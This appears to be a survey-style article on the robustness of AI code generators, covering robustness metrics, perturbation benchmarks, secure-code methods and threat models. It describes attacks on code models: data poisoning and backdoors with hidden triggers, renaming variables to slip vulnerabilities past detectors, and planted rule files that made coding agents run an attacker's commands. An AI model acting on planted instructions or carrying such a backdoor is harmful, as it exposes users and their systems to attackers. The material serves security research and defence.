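# Robustness of AI code generators: realistic attacks, risk assessment and formal verification

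## Code generators and the ways they can be disturbed

A code generator is a language model that writes program code, either on its own or as part of a larger tool. Programmers use them to finish a half-written line, write a function from a description in plain English, repair a bug or translate a program into another programming language. Robustness research is the study of what happens to the generated code when, for example, a colleague renames a variable, a user rewords a request, or an attacker plants misleading material where the model will read it. The resulting program may do the wrong thing, or it may do the right thing but have a security hole.

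### From a request to a program

Almost every code generator in use builds its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text: a keyword, a bracket, part of a name. The model takes the whole text so far and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the program is complete. If x stands for the input and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole program is a product:

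P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Developers first train the model to make this product large for text and code that people have written. They may then adapt it with example instructions and human judgements of its answers, as *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (Chochlov, English and Buckley, 2026) describes. The first stage rewards likely code, with no separate term for correctness or security, and public code contains plenty of mistakes to imitate.

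Suppose a model has to continue the line `if n % 2 ==` in a function that tests for even numbers, and it assigns "0" a probability of 0.95 and "1" a probability of 0.04 (the figures are invented). Software that always picks the most likely token writes the correct test every time, but software that samples in proportion to the probabilities writes the wrong one about once in 25 attempts, even when the prompt stays the same. A tester who rewords a request and gets a worse program therefore has to rule out chance before blaming the rewording.

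The formula also shows how a small change can have a large effect. The input x appears in every factor, so a new name in it can shift every later choice. Each chosen token also affects the ones after it. Once the model has written the line that loads an outdated library, for example, it will probably go on to use that library. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) adds a further reason, citing research on which tokens drive the predictions of code models. A small fraction of the syntax is often enough for a prediction, so changing one of those few tokens may change the answer.

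### What the different tools read and do

A completion tool reads the file that is open in the editor, sometimes with other parts of the project, and proposes the next tokens or lines. A chat assistant reads a request in ordinary language and the conversation so far, and returns a code fragment that the programmer may copy. An agent searches the repository (the project's stored files and their history), reads instruction files that the project keeps for such tools, runs commands, installs packages, and reads the resulting error messages and test logs. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next.

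Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, rank these ways of working by how much the tool does alone and how much a person still approves. ("Vibe coding" is programming mainly by describing the wanted result in plain language.)

| Level | What the tool does | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, autocomplete | Proposes the next tokens or lines | Every suggestion |
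| 1, guided generation | Writes fragments in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment |
| 2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes |
| 3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests and package installs | Single commands or risky steps |
| 4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result |
| 5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance work on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions |

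The important jumps for security come at levels 3 and 4. From level 3 on, a bad output can be an action on the programmer's machine or a build server rather than only a suggestion. At level 4, a faulty change can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The level depends on how people use a tool, so the same agent works at level 2 when a programmer approves each change and at level 4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

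An agent also reads text by many more people than a completion tool does. A completion tool mostly sees what the programmer and a few colleagues wrote. An agent's context may also include a bug report from a stranger or the documentation of a package that nobody on the team has opened. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests in which a planted rule file made assistants with terminal access run an attacker's commands. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the makers of coding agents respond mainly by restricting what the agent may do, and much less by filtering what it reads.

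### Where a disturbance can enter

The most direct way to disturb a code generator is to change its input at the time of use. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that replaces a function's name with one that looks and reads almost the same. The request means the same to a human reader, yet several models then wrote markedly worse code. Researchers call this an evasion attack or an adversarial attack. Prompt injection also changes the input, but the planted text contains instructions for the model to follow.

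An attacker can also act earlier, on the training data or on the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker might publish many source files in which a common encryption routine always has an insecure setting. If a developer collects those files along with millions of others for training, the finished model may suggest the insecure setting to its users. This attack requires no access to the developer's systems. In model poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training, for instance by altering an openly available model and offering it for download. Either method can create a backdoor, which means that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular variable name, that makes it give the attacker's output. Ordinary quality tests will tend to miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

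Finally, a model may leak secrets from its training data. Yang and colleagues report an experiment that extracted 43 leaked items from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Such leaks harm the people whose data was in the training set, but the code the model writes may still be sound, so leaks fall outside the question of robustness.

### What an attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. Yang and colleagues also include the training data and any defences in their definition. The attacker can use this access to compute gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would affect the model's error. In an image, the attacker can make such a change directly by darkening a pixel slightly. There is no intermediate value between two variable names, so white-box attacks on code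 need an extra step to get from the gradient to a real token. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer has published its parameters, and developers have it to their own models. Researchers use white-box attacks mostly to test a model or a defence under the worst conditions.

With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Some services return probabilities along with the answer, which makes weak points easier to find; others return only the answer. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model first and hope that it transfers to the target. Yang and colleagues, relying on a study of practitioners, consider transfer from a substitute with different training data the most practical kind of evasion. Outsiders seldom have the original data or the probabilities, and providers limit the number of queries. In one experiment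 they cite, examples built on small, older models also worked against large language models. In another, attackers first trained a local imitation on the target's answers, and their success rate rose by 8% on average.

### Finding failures and excluding them

Most evidence about the robustness of code generators comes from testing, in which the tester picks some perturbations, runs the model on them and counts the failures. Testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because it covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a function with ten local variables, each with 1,000 possible names, has roughly 10³⁰ versions. Testing a million versions per second for a year would cover only about 3 × 10¹³ of them. A random sample may still give a fair picture of how the model handles accidental changes, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make it fail.

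A proof can cover a whole set of input changes at once. It might show, for example, that no renaming of a program's variables changes the model's answer. But it requires an exact definition of which changes count and what a right answer is, and it covers nothing beyond that definition. One can write such a definition for renamed variables, though it takes care. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) points out that an inconsistent renaming or a shifted indent can break a program, while a comparable slip in prose would leave the meaning intact. For requests in English, there is no agreed list of all the wordings that mean the same thing. It is therefore much easier to prove properties of the finished program, which is written in a formal language, than of the exchange that produced it.

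### Where the research agenda comes from

Two systematic reviews from 2024 set out much of the research agenda. Yang and colleagues searched eight databases by keyword, followed the citations of the papers they found, and then selected papers by hand from security, artificial intelligence and software engineering, ending with 79. Chen and colleagues began with 10,267 publications from twelve leading journals and conferences, found only 14 relevant, and took their search terms from those. They searched six databases with 407 combinations of terms and got 12,142 distinct results. They filtered these down to 60 and added eight through citations, for a total of 68 papers from 2018 to August 2024. The total is the same in their May 2025 revision.

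Yang and colleagues name six directions for future work, three of which concern realism. Defences against poisoning usually assume that the defender has a clean copy of the training data, which may not be true, and new attacks easily get around them. Few studies try to transfer evasion attacks to real applications. Attacks on privacy often need more queries than a real service would allow. The other three directions are how one risk affects another, why attacks work, and the newest large models, whose particular dangers include prompt injection. As an example of one risk affecting another, they cite image recognition, where training a model against adversarial examples makes it leak more of its training data. They found no study that had checked this for code.

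The eleven challenges in Chen and colleagues' review are more technical. Researchers lack good measures of whether a human would notice a perturbation, and they do not always verify that a perturbed program still runs and behaves as before. Defences tend to reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computing power, and only 13 of the papers present them, while 56 present attacks. The review mentions mathematical proof of robustness in one sentence, with the warning that attackers could also benefit, since they could use a proof to see which inputs they need not try. Yang and colleagues' list of directions does not mention proof.

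The two reviews differ on how a model's size affects its vulnerability. Yang and colleagues argue that large models are easy to poison with little material because they memorise so well, whereas Chen and colleagues write that backdoors tend to become less effective as models grow. Neither review had much evidence from large models.

The main weakness of the early literature is that few of its attacks target code generators. Of the 40 adversarial attacks collected in the review by Chen and colleagues, four list code generation among their targets, and three more attack models that translate or repair code. Most of the others attack classifiers, which output a label such as "vulnerable" or the name of a program's likely author. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but a generator has many correct answers to the same request, so somebody has to run or inspect its output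 to know whether the attack did any harm. Poisoning research is more relevant, with seven of 16 attacks aimed at least partly at models that output code. The tested models are also old. The review lists CodeBERT, a small model from 2020 for analysing and searching code, in 24 studies and GPT-4 in one. The success rates in these papers show that such attacks are possible, but they are poor estimates of how often the same attacks would work on a current agent.

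Later reviews are broader but still find gaps. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security research), reviewed 149 papers and tested six recent models. They found benchmarks dominated by Python and toy problems, no standard datasets for security, and vulnerability detectors that meaning-preserving changes could mislead. Chochlov and colleagues, who reviewed 30 earlier reviews, call robustness "fragile across tasks and configurations". Some new studies also still use old models. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, used Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B to measure how much a task description must change before the code goes wrong. They found that robustness falls on more complex tasks, which is plausible for newer models but needs to be tested on them.

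The larger change since 2024 is in what researchers study. *SoK* (2026), another review in the same genre, shifts the focus from single vulnerable snippets to whole systems, and separates what a model knows about secure programming from what it writes. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research that documented more than 30 publicly registered vulnerabilities in major coding assistants already on the market. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies up to August 2026 and conclude that risk grows with an agent's authority. They add that most defences depend on the model's own judgement and address one threat at a time. They call for enforceable limits on what agents may do and common methods of measuring security.

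Research on the robustness of code generators faces three questions. Who could realistically attack a generator, and through which channel? How much does a test failure matter to the people who use the code? And what can anyone guarantee about the model or the program it writes that testing could not establish?

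## What it means for a code generator to be robust

For a classifier, robustness has a short definition. Suppose a model f labels programs as "vulnerable" or "safe", and N(x) is the set of altered versions of a program x that deserve the same label as x. The model is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

Applied to a code generator, the same check would compare two programs as text and find failures almost everywhere. A model asked to add up a list may write a loop for one wording of the request and call Python's built-in `sum` for another, and both programs work. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of models that reason in words before they write code, defines robustness as keeping behaviour correct and consistent when inputs look different but mean the same thing. Consistent programs can still be wrong, and a program that passes every test can still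 be insecure.

### Behaviour, correctness and security

Rewording a request can make the generated code insecure without changing its correctness as measured by tests. For example, a developer might ask a model for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database. Given the original wording, the model writes a program that sends the name to the database separately from the query. Given a new wording, it writes a program that inserts the name into the text of the query. Both programs find the right customer for every ordinary name, so both pass the tests. But someone who enters a piece of database code instead of a name can make the second program return other customers' records.

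A model can also have perfectly stable behaviour and be useless, if it makes the same mistake under every wording of a prompt. A change in behaviour can even help the user, as when a model fails on the first wording and succeeds on the second. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which property the tester compared.

Checking correctness takes a set of tests, and checking security takes an analysis tool or an actual attack. Comparing two programs' behaviour does not require knowing the right answer, but no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Paul and colleagues deal with this by generating test inputs from both programs, running both on all of them, and counting a failure if any result differs. Their method misses differences that no test input triggers and differences that the tests do not observe, such as in running time.

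### When a change preserves meaning

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) strictly define what makes a change to existing code meaning-preserving. On every input, the new program must return the same value or raise the same error as the old one, have the same external effects, and halt whenever the old one does. They applied each of 14 kinds of change to three Python projects and ran the projects' own test suites, nearly 43,000 tests in all, and no test's outcome changed. They note that this is strong evidence but not proof, because test suites do not cover everything.

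The strict definition is about what the computer does with the code. A code generator also reads names and comments, which programmers write for each other, and a change can make this text misleading without altering the program's behaviour. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a change as small if it would not alter a person's response. A useful check for any test is therefore whether the change would also mislead a competent programmer.

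Renaming the variable `total_price` to `tp` briefly slows a reader, but renaming it to `discount` could easily lead a hurried programmer to subtract it from something. A careful programmer would check where the value comes from. A model misled by the new name has failed to trace the code, a real weakness that hurried programmers share. If the name belongs to a function that nobody has written yet, there is no code to trace. The name is then part of the request, so changing it may change the task.

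Programmers skip dead code when it plainly never runs. Mahmud and colleagues made some of their dead code harder to ignore by planting unused methods and text that contained keywords from the bug report, so that searches of the project turned up false leads. In one run, these misled an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A person would also lose some time on the false leads, but could check that nothing uses the planted code.

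A programmer can still understand a request with a typing error such as "wrihe a function". But an error that produces another real word can change the meaning. If "sort by date" becomes "sort by data", a programmer has to guess or ask. Automatic synonym replacement can also change the meaning. One benchmark turns a request to find words of at least four characters "in a string" into one for words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain", which loses the technical term for a piece of text.

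A paraphrase can be clearer than the original request. "Remove the duplicates from this list" leaves it unclear whether the remaining items should stay in order, but "Remove the duplicates, keeping the first of each" specifies that they should. If the model writes a different program for the second request, it has used the new information properly, and a tester would be wrong to count the difference as a failure.

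Paraphrases can also introduce an ambiguity. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The reworded version asks the model to check that "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which many people would read as a condition on every pair. A reader has to check the worked examples under the request to rule out that interpretation.

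### From arbitrary names to natural ones

Early attacks on code models were designed with little regard for human readers. MHM (Metropolis–Hastings Modifier), published in 2020, renames variables by trial and error and tends to keep the names that push a classifier towards the wrong label. The program runs as before, but a variable may end up with a name no programmer would give it. Such an attack shows that the model relies on names, but a colleague reviewing the code would notice that something was odd.

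ALERT, which Zhou Yang and three co-authors published in 2022, also required the new names to look natural. It uses a language model to generate candidate names based on the surrounding code. It still targeted classifiers, which predicted vulnerabilities, recognised copied code or identified a program's author.

Both kinds of renaming are still in use. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair Java programs, renames only one identifier per program and gives it a natural name, so a drop in the score cannot be due to bizarre names. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which generates variants of hacking exercises to test agents, uses random programming terms and random strings in several languages. Its variants can show whether an agent needs helpful names at all, but they are a weaker test of how it would cope with a colleague's ordinary renaming.

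### Measuring worst-case correctness

The best-known robustness metrics for code generators come from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with more than 30 kinds of change to task descriptions, function names, code structure and layout. *ReCode* uses changes that occur in ordinary programming and applies them at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones. Five annotators compared original and changed prompts. A majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs, so for about one pair in ten, a failure might be due to a flaw in the benchmark. The annotators also rated the changed prompts less natural, at an average of 0.75 and 0.80 on two sets of tasks, against 0.92 for the originals.

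For each task and each kind of change, the tester creates s changed prompts. The model counts as robust on the task only if it writes a correct program for all s of them. With N tasks and one program per prompt, the three metrics are:

Robust pass rate = (tasks solved under all s variants) / N

Robust drop = (ordinary pass rate − robust pass rate) / ordinary pass rate

Robust relative = (L + G) / N

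L is the number of tasks that the model solves with the original prompt but fails with at least one variant. G is the number it fails with the original prompt but solves with at least one variant. The third metric is thus the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction.

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks with the original prompts and 50 under all five variants. Its robust pass rate is 50%, and its robust drop is (70 − 50) / 70, or 28.6%. If those 50 tasks are all among the original 70, the model fails 20 of the tasks it first solved under at least one variant, so L is 20. If it also solves 6 of the 30 tasks it first failed under at least one variant, G is 6 and the share of flipped results is (20 + 6) / 100, or 26%.

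When the model samples n programs for each prompt, the definition needs one more step. For each task, let r be the number of the n rounds in which the programs for all s variants are correct. The chance that k rounds drawn from the n include at least one such success is

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The robust pass rate is the average of this over all tasks.

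The result depends heavily on how many variants the tester uses. Suppose each variant has a 5% chance of making the model fail, independently of the others. The model then succeeds on all of five variants 77% of the time, but on all of 50 variants only 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues' summary score for task descriptions requires success under 50 variants, five for each of ten kinds of change. It is therefore a much stricter test than one with five variants in total, and its scores are not comparable with those from studies that used fewer variants.

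Chance can produce the same effect. If a model samples its tokens and solves a certain kind of task 95% of the time, it would solve all five "variants" only 77% of the time even if they were exact copies of the original prompt. The formula would then show a robust drop of about 18.5%. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by having the models always choose the most likely token. This is harder to do with agents, so tests of agents need repeated runs on the unchanged task.

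The original scores are now of historical interest. The strongest model in the test, CodeGen-16B-mono from 2022, solved 30.5% of the tasks in the standard HumanEval set, and 12.8% when it had to succeed under every change to the description. When the prompt contained half of the finished program, changes to the structure of that code cut its score from 54.9% to 15.9%. The weaker GPT-J had the smallest share of flipped results under changed descriptions, 11% against CodeGen's 35%, largely because it solved so few tasks. A low share of flips therefore suggests robustness only in a model that solves many tasks.

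A large drop may also mean that the test was in the model's training data. One of ReCode's examples is a slightly garbled request to determine whether all numbers in a list "are different from each other are not". The model InCoder-6B answered it correctly but wrote the opposite condition when given a clean paraphrase, which a person would find easier. One possible explanation is that the garbled original, which was public, was in the training data.

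Djiré and colleagues use this idea to look for memorised benchmarks. They change an input in steps and measure sensitivity as the largest fall in performance between consecutive steps. Across eight openly available models and 19 sets of tasks, StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some sets, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most. They add that high sensitivity may also mean the model never learned the underlying skill, so the score alone does not prove memorisation.

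### The worst case and ordinary use

Suppose a model writes correct code for 999 of the 1,000 ways people word a request. If all the wordings are equally common, it succeeds 99.9% of the time in ordinary use, but its worst-case score on that task is zero. A programmer choosing a tool cares mostly about the average, while the worst case matters against an attacker who can choose the wording. The next section discusses who could do so. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security is therefore a worst-case property, and that good average results on friendly prompts create a false sense of safety.

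Fully measuring robustness in ordinary use would require knowing how often people use each wording, and nobody has that data for coding requests. Paul and colleagues use a narrower measure, which is how much a given description can be changed by replacing words with similar ones before the generated program behaves differently. They call the method scenario domain analysis, where a scenario is a defined kind of use, such as describing a Java task in slightly different words.

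For a task description t, let Δ(t) be the distance to the nearest wording at which the model fails. Let ∇(t) be the distance to the farthest wording for which the model succeeds on it and on every wording closer to t. If the model succeeds at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and fails at 0.7, then ∇(t) is 0.5 and Δ(t) is 0.7. The two values differ because no wording lies at a distance between them, whereas for images they would meet because there is always another image in between. The model's robustness is the pair of averages of ∇(t) and Δ(t) over all tasks.

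To estimate these, the software replaces up to a set number of words in the description with close neighbours from a word map, in which words used in similar contexts lie near each other. It gives the resulting paraphrases to the model one by one, in order of increasing distance from the original. It stops at the first failure and records the distances of that paraphrase and the last successful one. If nothing fails, it generates more paraphrases. Paul and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right values if the paraphrases belong to the scenario and include every possible wording up to the first failure. They concede that in practice one can only check these conditions informally. The measured distance is therefore an estimate, without the guarantee that a certified radius provides.

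On 900 Java tasks, the method needed about 15 model calls per task. On average, the models began to write different programs once two or three words had changed, each replaced by roughly its second or third closest neighbour. The distance measure that best separated the four models was a model trained to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing, and by that measure Gemini Pro 1.0 was the most robust. Two of the other measures showed no significant differences between the models.

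Many of the paraphrases are not harmless, so this is not good evidence that two harmless synonyms are enough to break a code generator. One example in the paper replaces two words, each with one of its two closest neighbours, and the resulting prompt asks for a program to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". The models failed, on average, at about this size of change, but this prompt would puzzle a programmer too. Paul and colleagues deliberately include such errors on the grounds that users make mistakes, though few users would make this one. The four models also date from 2023 or earlier, although the paper was revised in November 2026.

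The word "expected" in the method's description refers to an average over tasks. Within each task, the method looks for the nearest failure, however unlikely anyone is to choose that wording. The result is therefore an average of worst cases and does not give the probability that a user's next request will fail.

### Agents in rewritten projects

Mahmud and colleagues tested how well agents repair bugs in projects whose code has been rewritten without changing what it does. They took 54 real bug reports from two public collections, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, each with tests that a successful repair must pass. For every report, they made 20 variants of the project, each with three kinds of change chosen at random. The changes typically affected about 7% of the lines and always included edits to the files that the agent had to repair.

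Each agent combined one of four models with one of two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese models, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Testing these eight agents on the two collections gave 16 configurations. Each agent worked 20 times on the original project and once on each variant, for 17,280 runs in all.

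The authors derive the choice of one run per variant from a formula. Let R be the number of runs on changed projects, K the number of runs on each variant, σ² the variance in success probability between variants, and ν the average variance due to chance on a single variant. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

(Kσ² + ν) / R.

With R fixed, it is smallest when K is 1, because a run on a new variant gives information about both sources of variation, not only about chance as a repeat of an old variant does.

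The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. Six of these drops were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 16 tests. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 bug reports accounted for about two thirds of it. These effects are modest compared with ReCode's, but the two sets of results measure different things. Mahmud and colleagues report an average over random changes, which they regard as a lower limit on the damage a deliberate attacker could do.

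No model was the most robust in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the fewest points of the four models with the simpler scaffold (0.2) and the most with the other (5.5). In both collections, the models lost fewer points on average with the simpler scaffold. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model's robustness score holds for every product built on that model.

The changes also raised the cost of a successful run on SWE-bench Verified in all eight configurations, by between 4.0% and 22.9%. Among 20 runs examined, an agent using Kimi blamed a failed test on a harmlessly split piece of text and submitted a wrong repair. An agent using MiniMax noticed the strange code, found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced it, and undid the changes before finishing. The study limited the number of false leads because agents in earlier trials had undone the changes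 so often.

Claude Opus 4.5 is now several releases old. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) includes a more recent model in its tests of whether agents can analyse security flaws, which involves reading code more than writing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the company's Codex agent, succeeded in 63.3% of cases on the original code. Its average success rate fell to 49.7% after artificial changes of the kind common in earlier research, and to 36.8% after changes modelled on real development work. Renaming identifiers was especially effective, lowering the rate to 23.3%, but according to the paper this is easy to counter by giving identifiers sensible names again before the analysis.

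Newer models differ in how they respond to perturbation. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was 99.1% accurate on the original problems but scored −19.5 on the study's measure of change under perturbation. Gemini 3 Pro was just as accurate on the originals and scored +0.25. When the altered inputs made the program stop with an error, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer only 14.8% of the time, against 72% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. A code generator needs to predict what existing code does when it builds on that code, but the study did not measure the code that the models write.

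These results suggest that recent models are still sensitive to meaning-preserving changes, and that the degree depends heavily on the task. Agents repairing bugs lost a few points, perhaps because they can run the tests and try again. Losses were much larger on tasks where the model has to understand the code by reading it.

### Training on perturbed data

An obvious remedy is to train the model on disturbed requests as well as clean ones. Liu and colleagues tried this on five small models, one of them in two numerical formats, which gave six starting points. They introduced typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense and paraphrases into a set of about 30,000 programming exercises, and trained 198 versions of the models on different mixtures. The average results on HumanEval were:

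| Additional training | Solved, original prompts | Solved, perturbed prompts | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Clean exercises | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Perturbed exercises | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from training on exercises, whether or not they were perturbed. The untrained models were built to continue text, and the exercises taught them to follow instructions, which may be why even clean exercises helped so much. Perturbing the exercises raised the score on perturbed prompts by half a percentage point and lowered the score on original prompts by a full point. The relative drop shrinks when the score on perturbed prompts rises, but also when the score on original prompts falls. It shrank from 12.8% to 8.2%, and more than half of that change comes from the lower score on original prompts.

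The benefit also varied between models. CodeLlama-7B solved 29.3% of the perturbed tasks after perturbed training, against 25.4% after clean training. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, did worse after perturbed training, at 42.4% against 45.2%. Training on typing errors helped more than training on paraphrased sentences, which made no significant difference. A mixture with 50% to 70% perturbed exercises gave the best balance.

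The models have between one and seven billion parameters, and all appeared in 2023 or earlier. Current models have already been trained extensively to follow instructions, which is most of what worked here. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a large further gain from adding typing errors.

### Secure code generation under changed prompts

Several methods aim to make models write secure code, but their developers have mostly tested them on well-formed prompts. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on altered prompts. SVEN puts a learned set of numbers in front of the prompt to steer the model. SafeCoder trains the model on examples of secure and insecure code. PromSec has a model write a program, checks it with an analysis tool, and revises the prompt until the tool finds no more vulnerabilities.

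The first part of the test used each method's own measure of security. Rewriting comments as questions that a beginner might ask lowered SVEN's rate of secure programs by 9 points, from 93.7% on the original prompts, and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 86.3%. Reversing security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation", lowered SVEN's rate by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8.4. Reversing the advice changes the meaning of the request, and a model that obeys is following the prompt, so this is a fair test only of methods that are claimed to produce secure code whatever the user wants.

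Even the beginner's questions are a borderline case. *Position*, by the same group, presents a pair of prompts as equivalent. The original comment asks the model to construct a command to get a user's information. The new one asks how to use a particular Python module to run a shell command for this purpose. In a shell command, careless handling of a username lets an attacker run other commands. *Position* describes SafeCoder's loss of 2.7 points as minor sensitivity, but part of the loss may be due to the detail added in the new prompt.

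PromSec's share of secure programs appeared to rise under every change, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing prompts trigger more rounds of repair. They also question the measurement, because it relied on a single analysis tool and nobody had checked whether the programs still worked.

The second part of the test therefore ran all three methods on the same Python tasks, with unit tests that check both function and security. CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, also checked the generated programs. If a method produced no program, that counted as a failure.

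| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL, original prompts | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passes unit tests, original prompts | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes unit tests, beginner's questions | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Does not work, original prompts | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The gap between the first two rows is far larger than the effect of any rewording. Analysis tools look for dangerous patterns, and a program that has lost its essential parts may contain none. In one of the paper's examples, PromSec produced a function that all the tools rated secure, although it crashed on the first call because it treated a web request as the wrong type of object.

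The exact rates are less certain than the gap. The paper also reports the share of programs that pass both the unit tests and every analyser: 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These figures contradict the table, because this joint share cannot exceed the share that passes the unit tests. The discrepancy matters most for PromSec, whose unit-test rate falls by almost two thirds under the beginner's questions while its joint rate barely moves, from 15.5% to 15.2%.

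Much of SafeCoder's loss comes from missing answers rather than insecure ones. With the beginner's questions, it produced a program in only 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. *Position* cites an earlier test of both security and function, on different tasks, in which 71.9% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.1% were both secure and working.

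## What makes an attack scenario realistic

Suppose a code generator leaves out a safety check when a variable is named `val2` instead of `value`. This is a weakness in the model, but whether anyone could use it to cause harm depends mostly on who chooses the name. To answer such questions, security researchers write a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and of what the attacker must hide.

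### The parts of a threat model

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capabilities (what they can change or observe). Grosse and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider cost, because attackers only act if they expect to gain more than they spend. Yang and colleagues add that an attack on a code model usually has to go unnoticed by both people and software. The table applies these five factors to a hypothetical attacker who wants a company to ship programs with weak encryption.

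| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What does the attacker want to happen? | The company's new programs encrypt customer data badly |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the model and its users? | Which coding assistant the company uses, but not the model's parameters |
| Access | What can the attacker change or observe? | Public code that may end up in the training data |
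| Budget | How much money and time, and how many queries, can the attacker spend? | A few thousand dollars |
| Need to stay unnoticed | Who must not notice the attack? | The model's developer and the company's code reviewers |

Chen and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which only have to make the model give any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which have to make it give a particular one. The attacker in the table needs a targeted attack, since a program that just crashes would leak no customer data.

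The parts of an attack scenario limit each other. For example, an attack that takes 10,000 queries to a commercial model costs money, and the provider may notice the unusual traffic and close the account.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to see how well the usual research assumptions match practice. For each of the six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning and evasion, some respondents had systems that met the attacker's requirements. But they found research "too generous with the attacker". Many poisoning studies assumed control over more training data than companies let outsiders touch, and many black-box attacks needed more queries than a real system would allow. They excluded people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the results describe companies that build or adapt models better than programmers who use a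 coding assistant.

### From a failure to a security problem

A failure in a robustness test becomes a security problem only if four things are true:

1. The model fails on some input.
2. An attacker can place that input where the model will read it.
3. The attacker gains something from the failure.
4. No later check catches the bad output before it does harm.

Most perturbation studies show only that altering a prompt can change the generated code. The tester writes the altered prompt and gives it to the model directly, so these studies don't examine how an outsider could do the same. Many also measure whether the generated program still works, but a broken program is of little use to an attacker, because the programmer will probably notice that it fails its tests and rewrite it.

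Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that it also protects users from accidental failures. If a tool answers 100 million requests a day and one in a million happens to contain wording that breaks the model, 100 requests a day will produce a bad program without any attack. Anyone who later discovers the resulting vulnerabilities will be able to exploit some of them. Worst-case testing can find such wordings before users do.

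This is a good reason to run the tests, but a worst-case search does not measure how often such accidents happen. Random changes like those Mahmud and colleagues used are a better guide, although they too only approximate what programmers write.

### Who controls the input

An attacker who wants to fool a defect detector is in a strong position because they write the code it checks. Suppose an open-source project runs a detector on every contribution, and a contributor wants to slip in a vulnerability. The contributor can rename variables until the detector labels the code "safe", which gets the vulnerability past one of the project's checks. They gain directly if the project accepts it. The code must still work and a human reviewer may read it, so natural-looking names of the kind ALERT produces are worth the extra effort. Malware authors have the same advantage over malware detectors, as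 do programmers who want to hide from models that identify authors by their code.

The person who prompts a code generator normally wants a good program, so they have no reason to search for a variable name that makes the model fail. The attacker is someone else, who must get text into that person's prompt before any perturbation can work. If the tool reads only the open file, the attacker must have written part of that file. The attacker also cannot see the rest of the prompt, so a perturbation tuned to one piece of code may have no effect in another. An agent that reads bug reports and documentation from outsiders is much easier to reach, and the next section covers such attacks.

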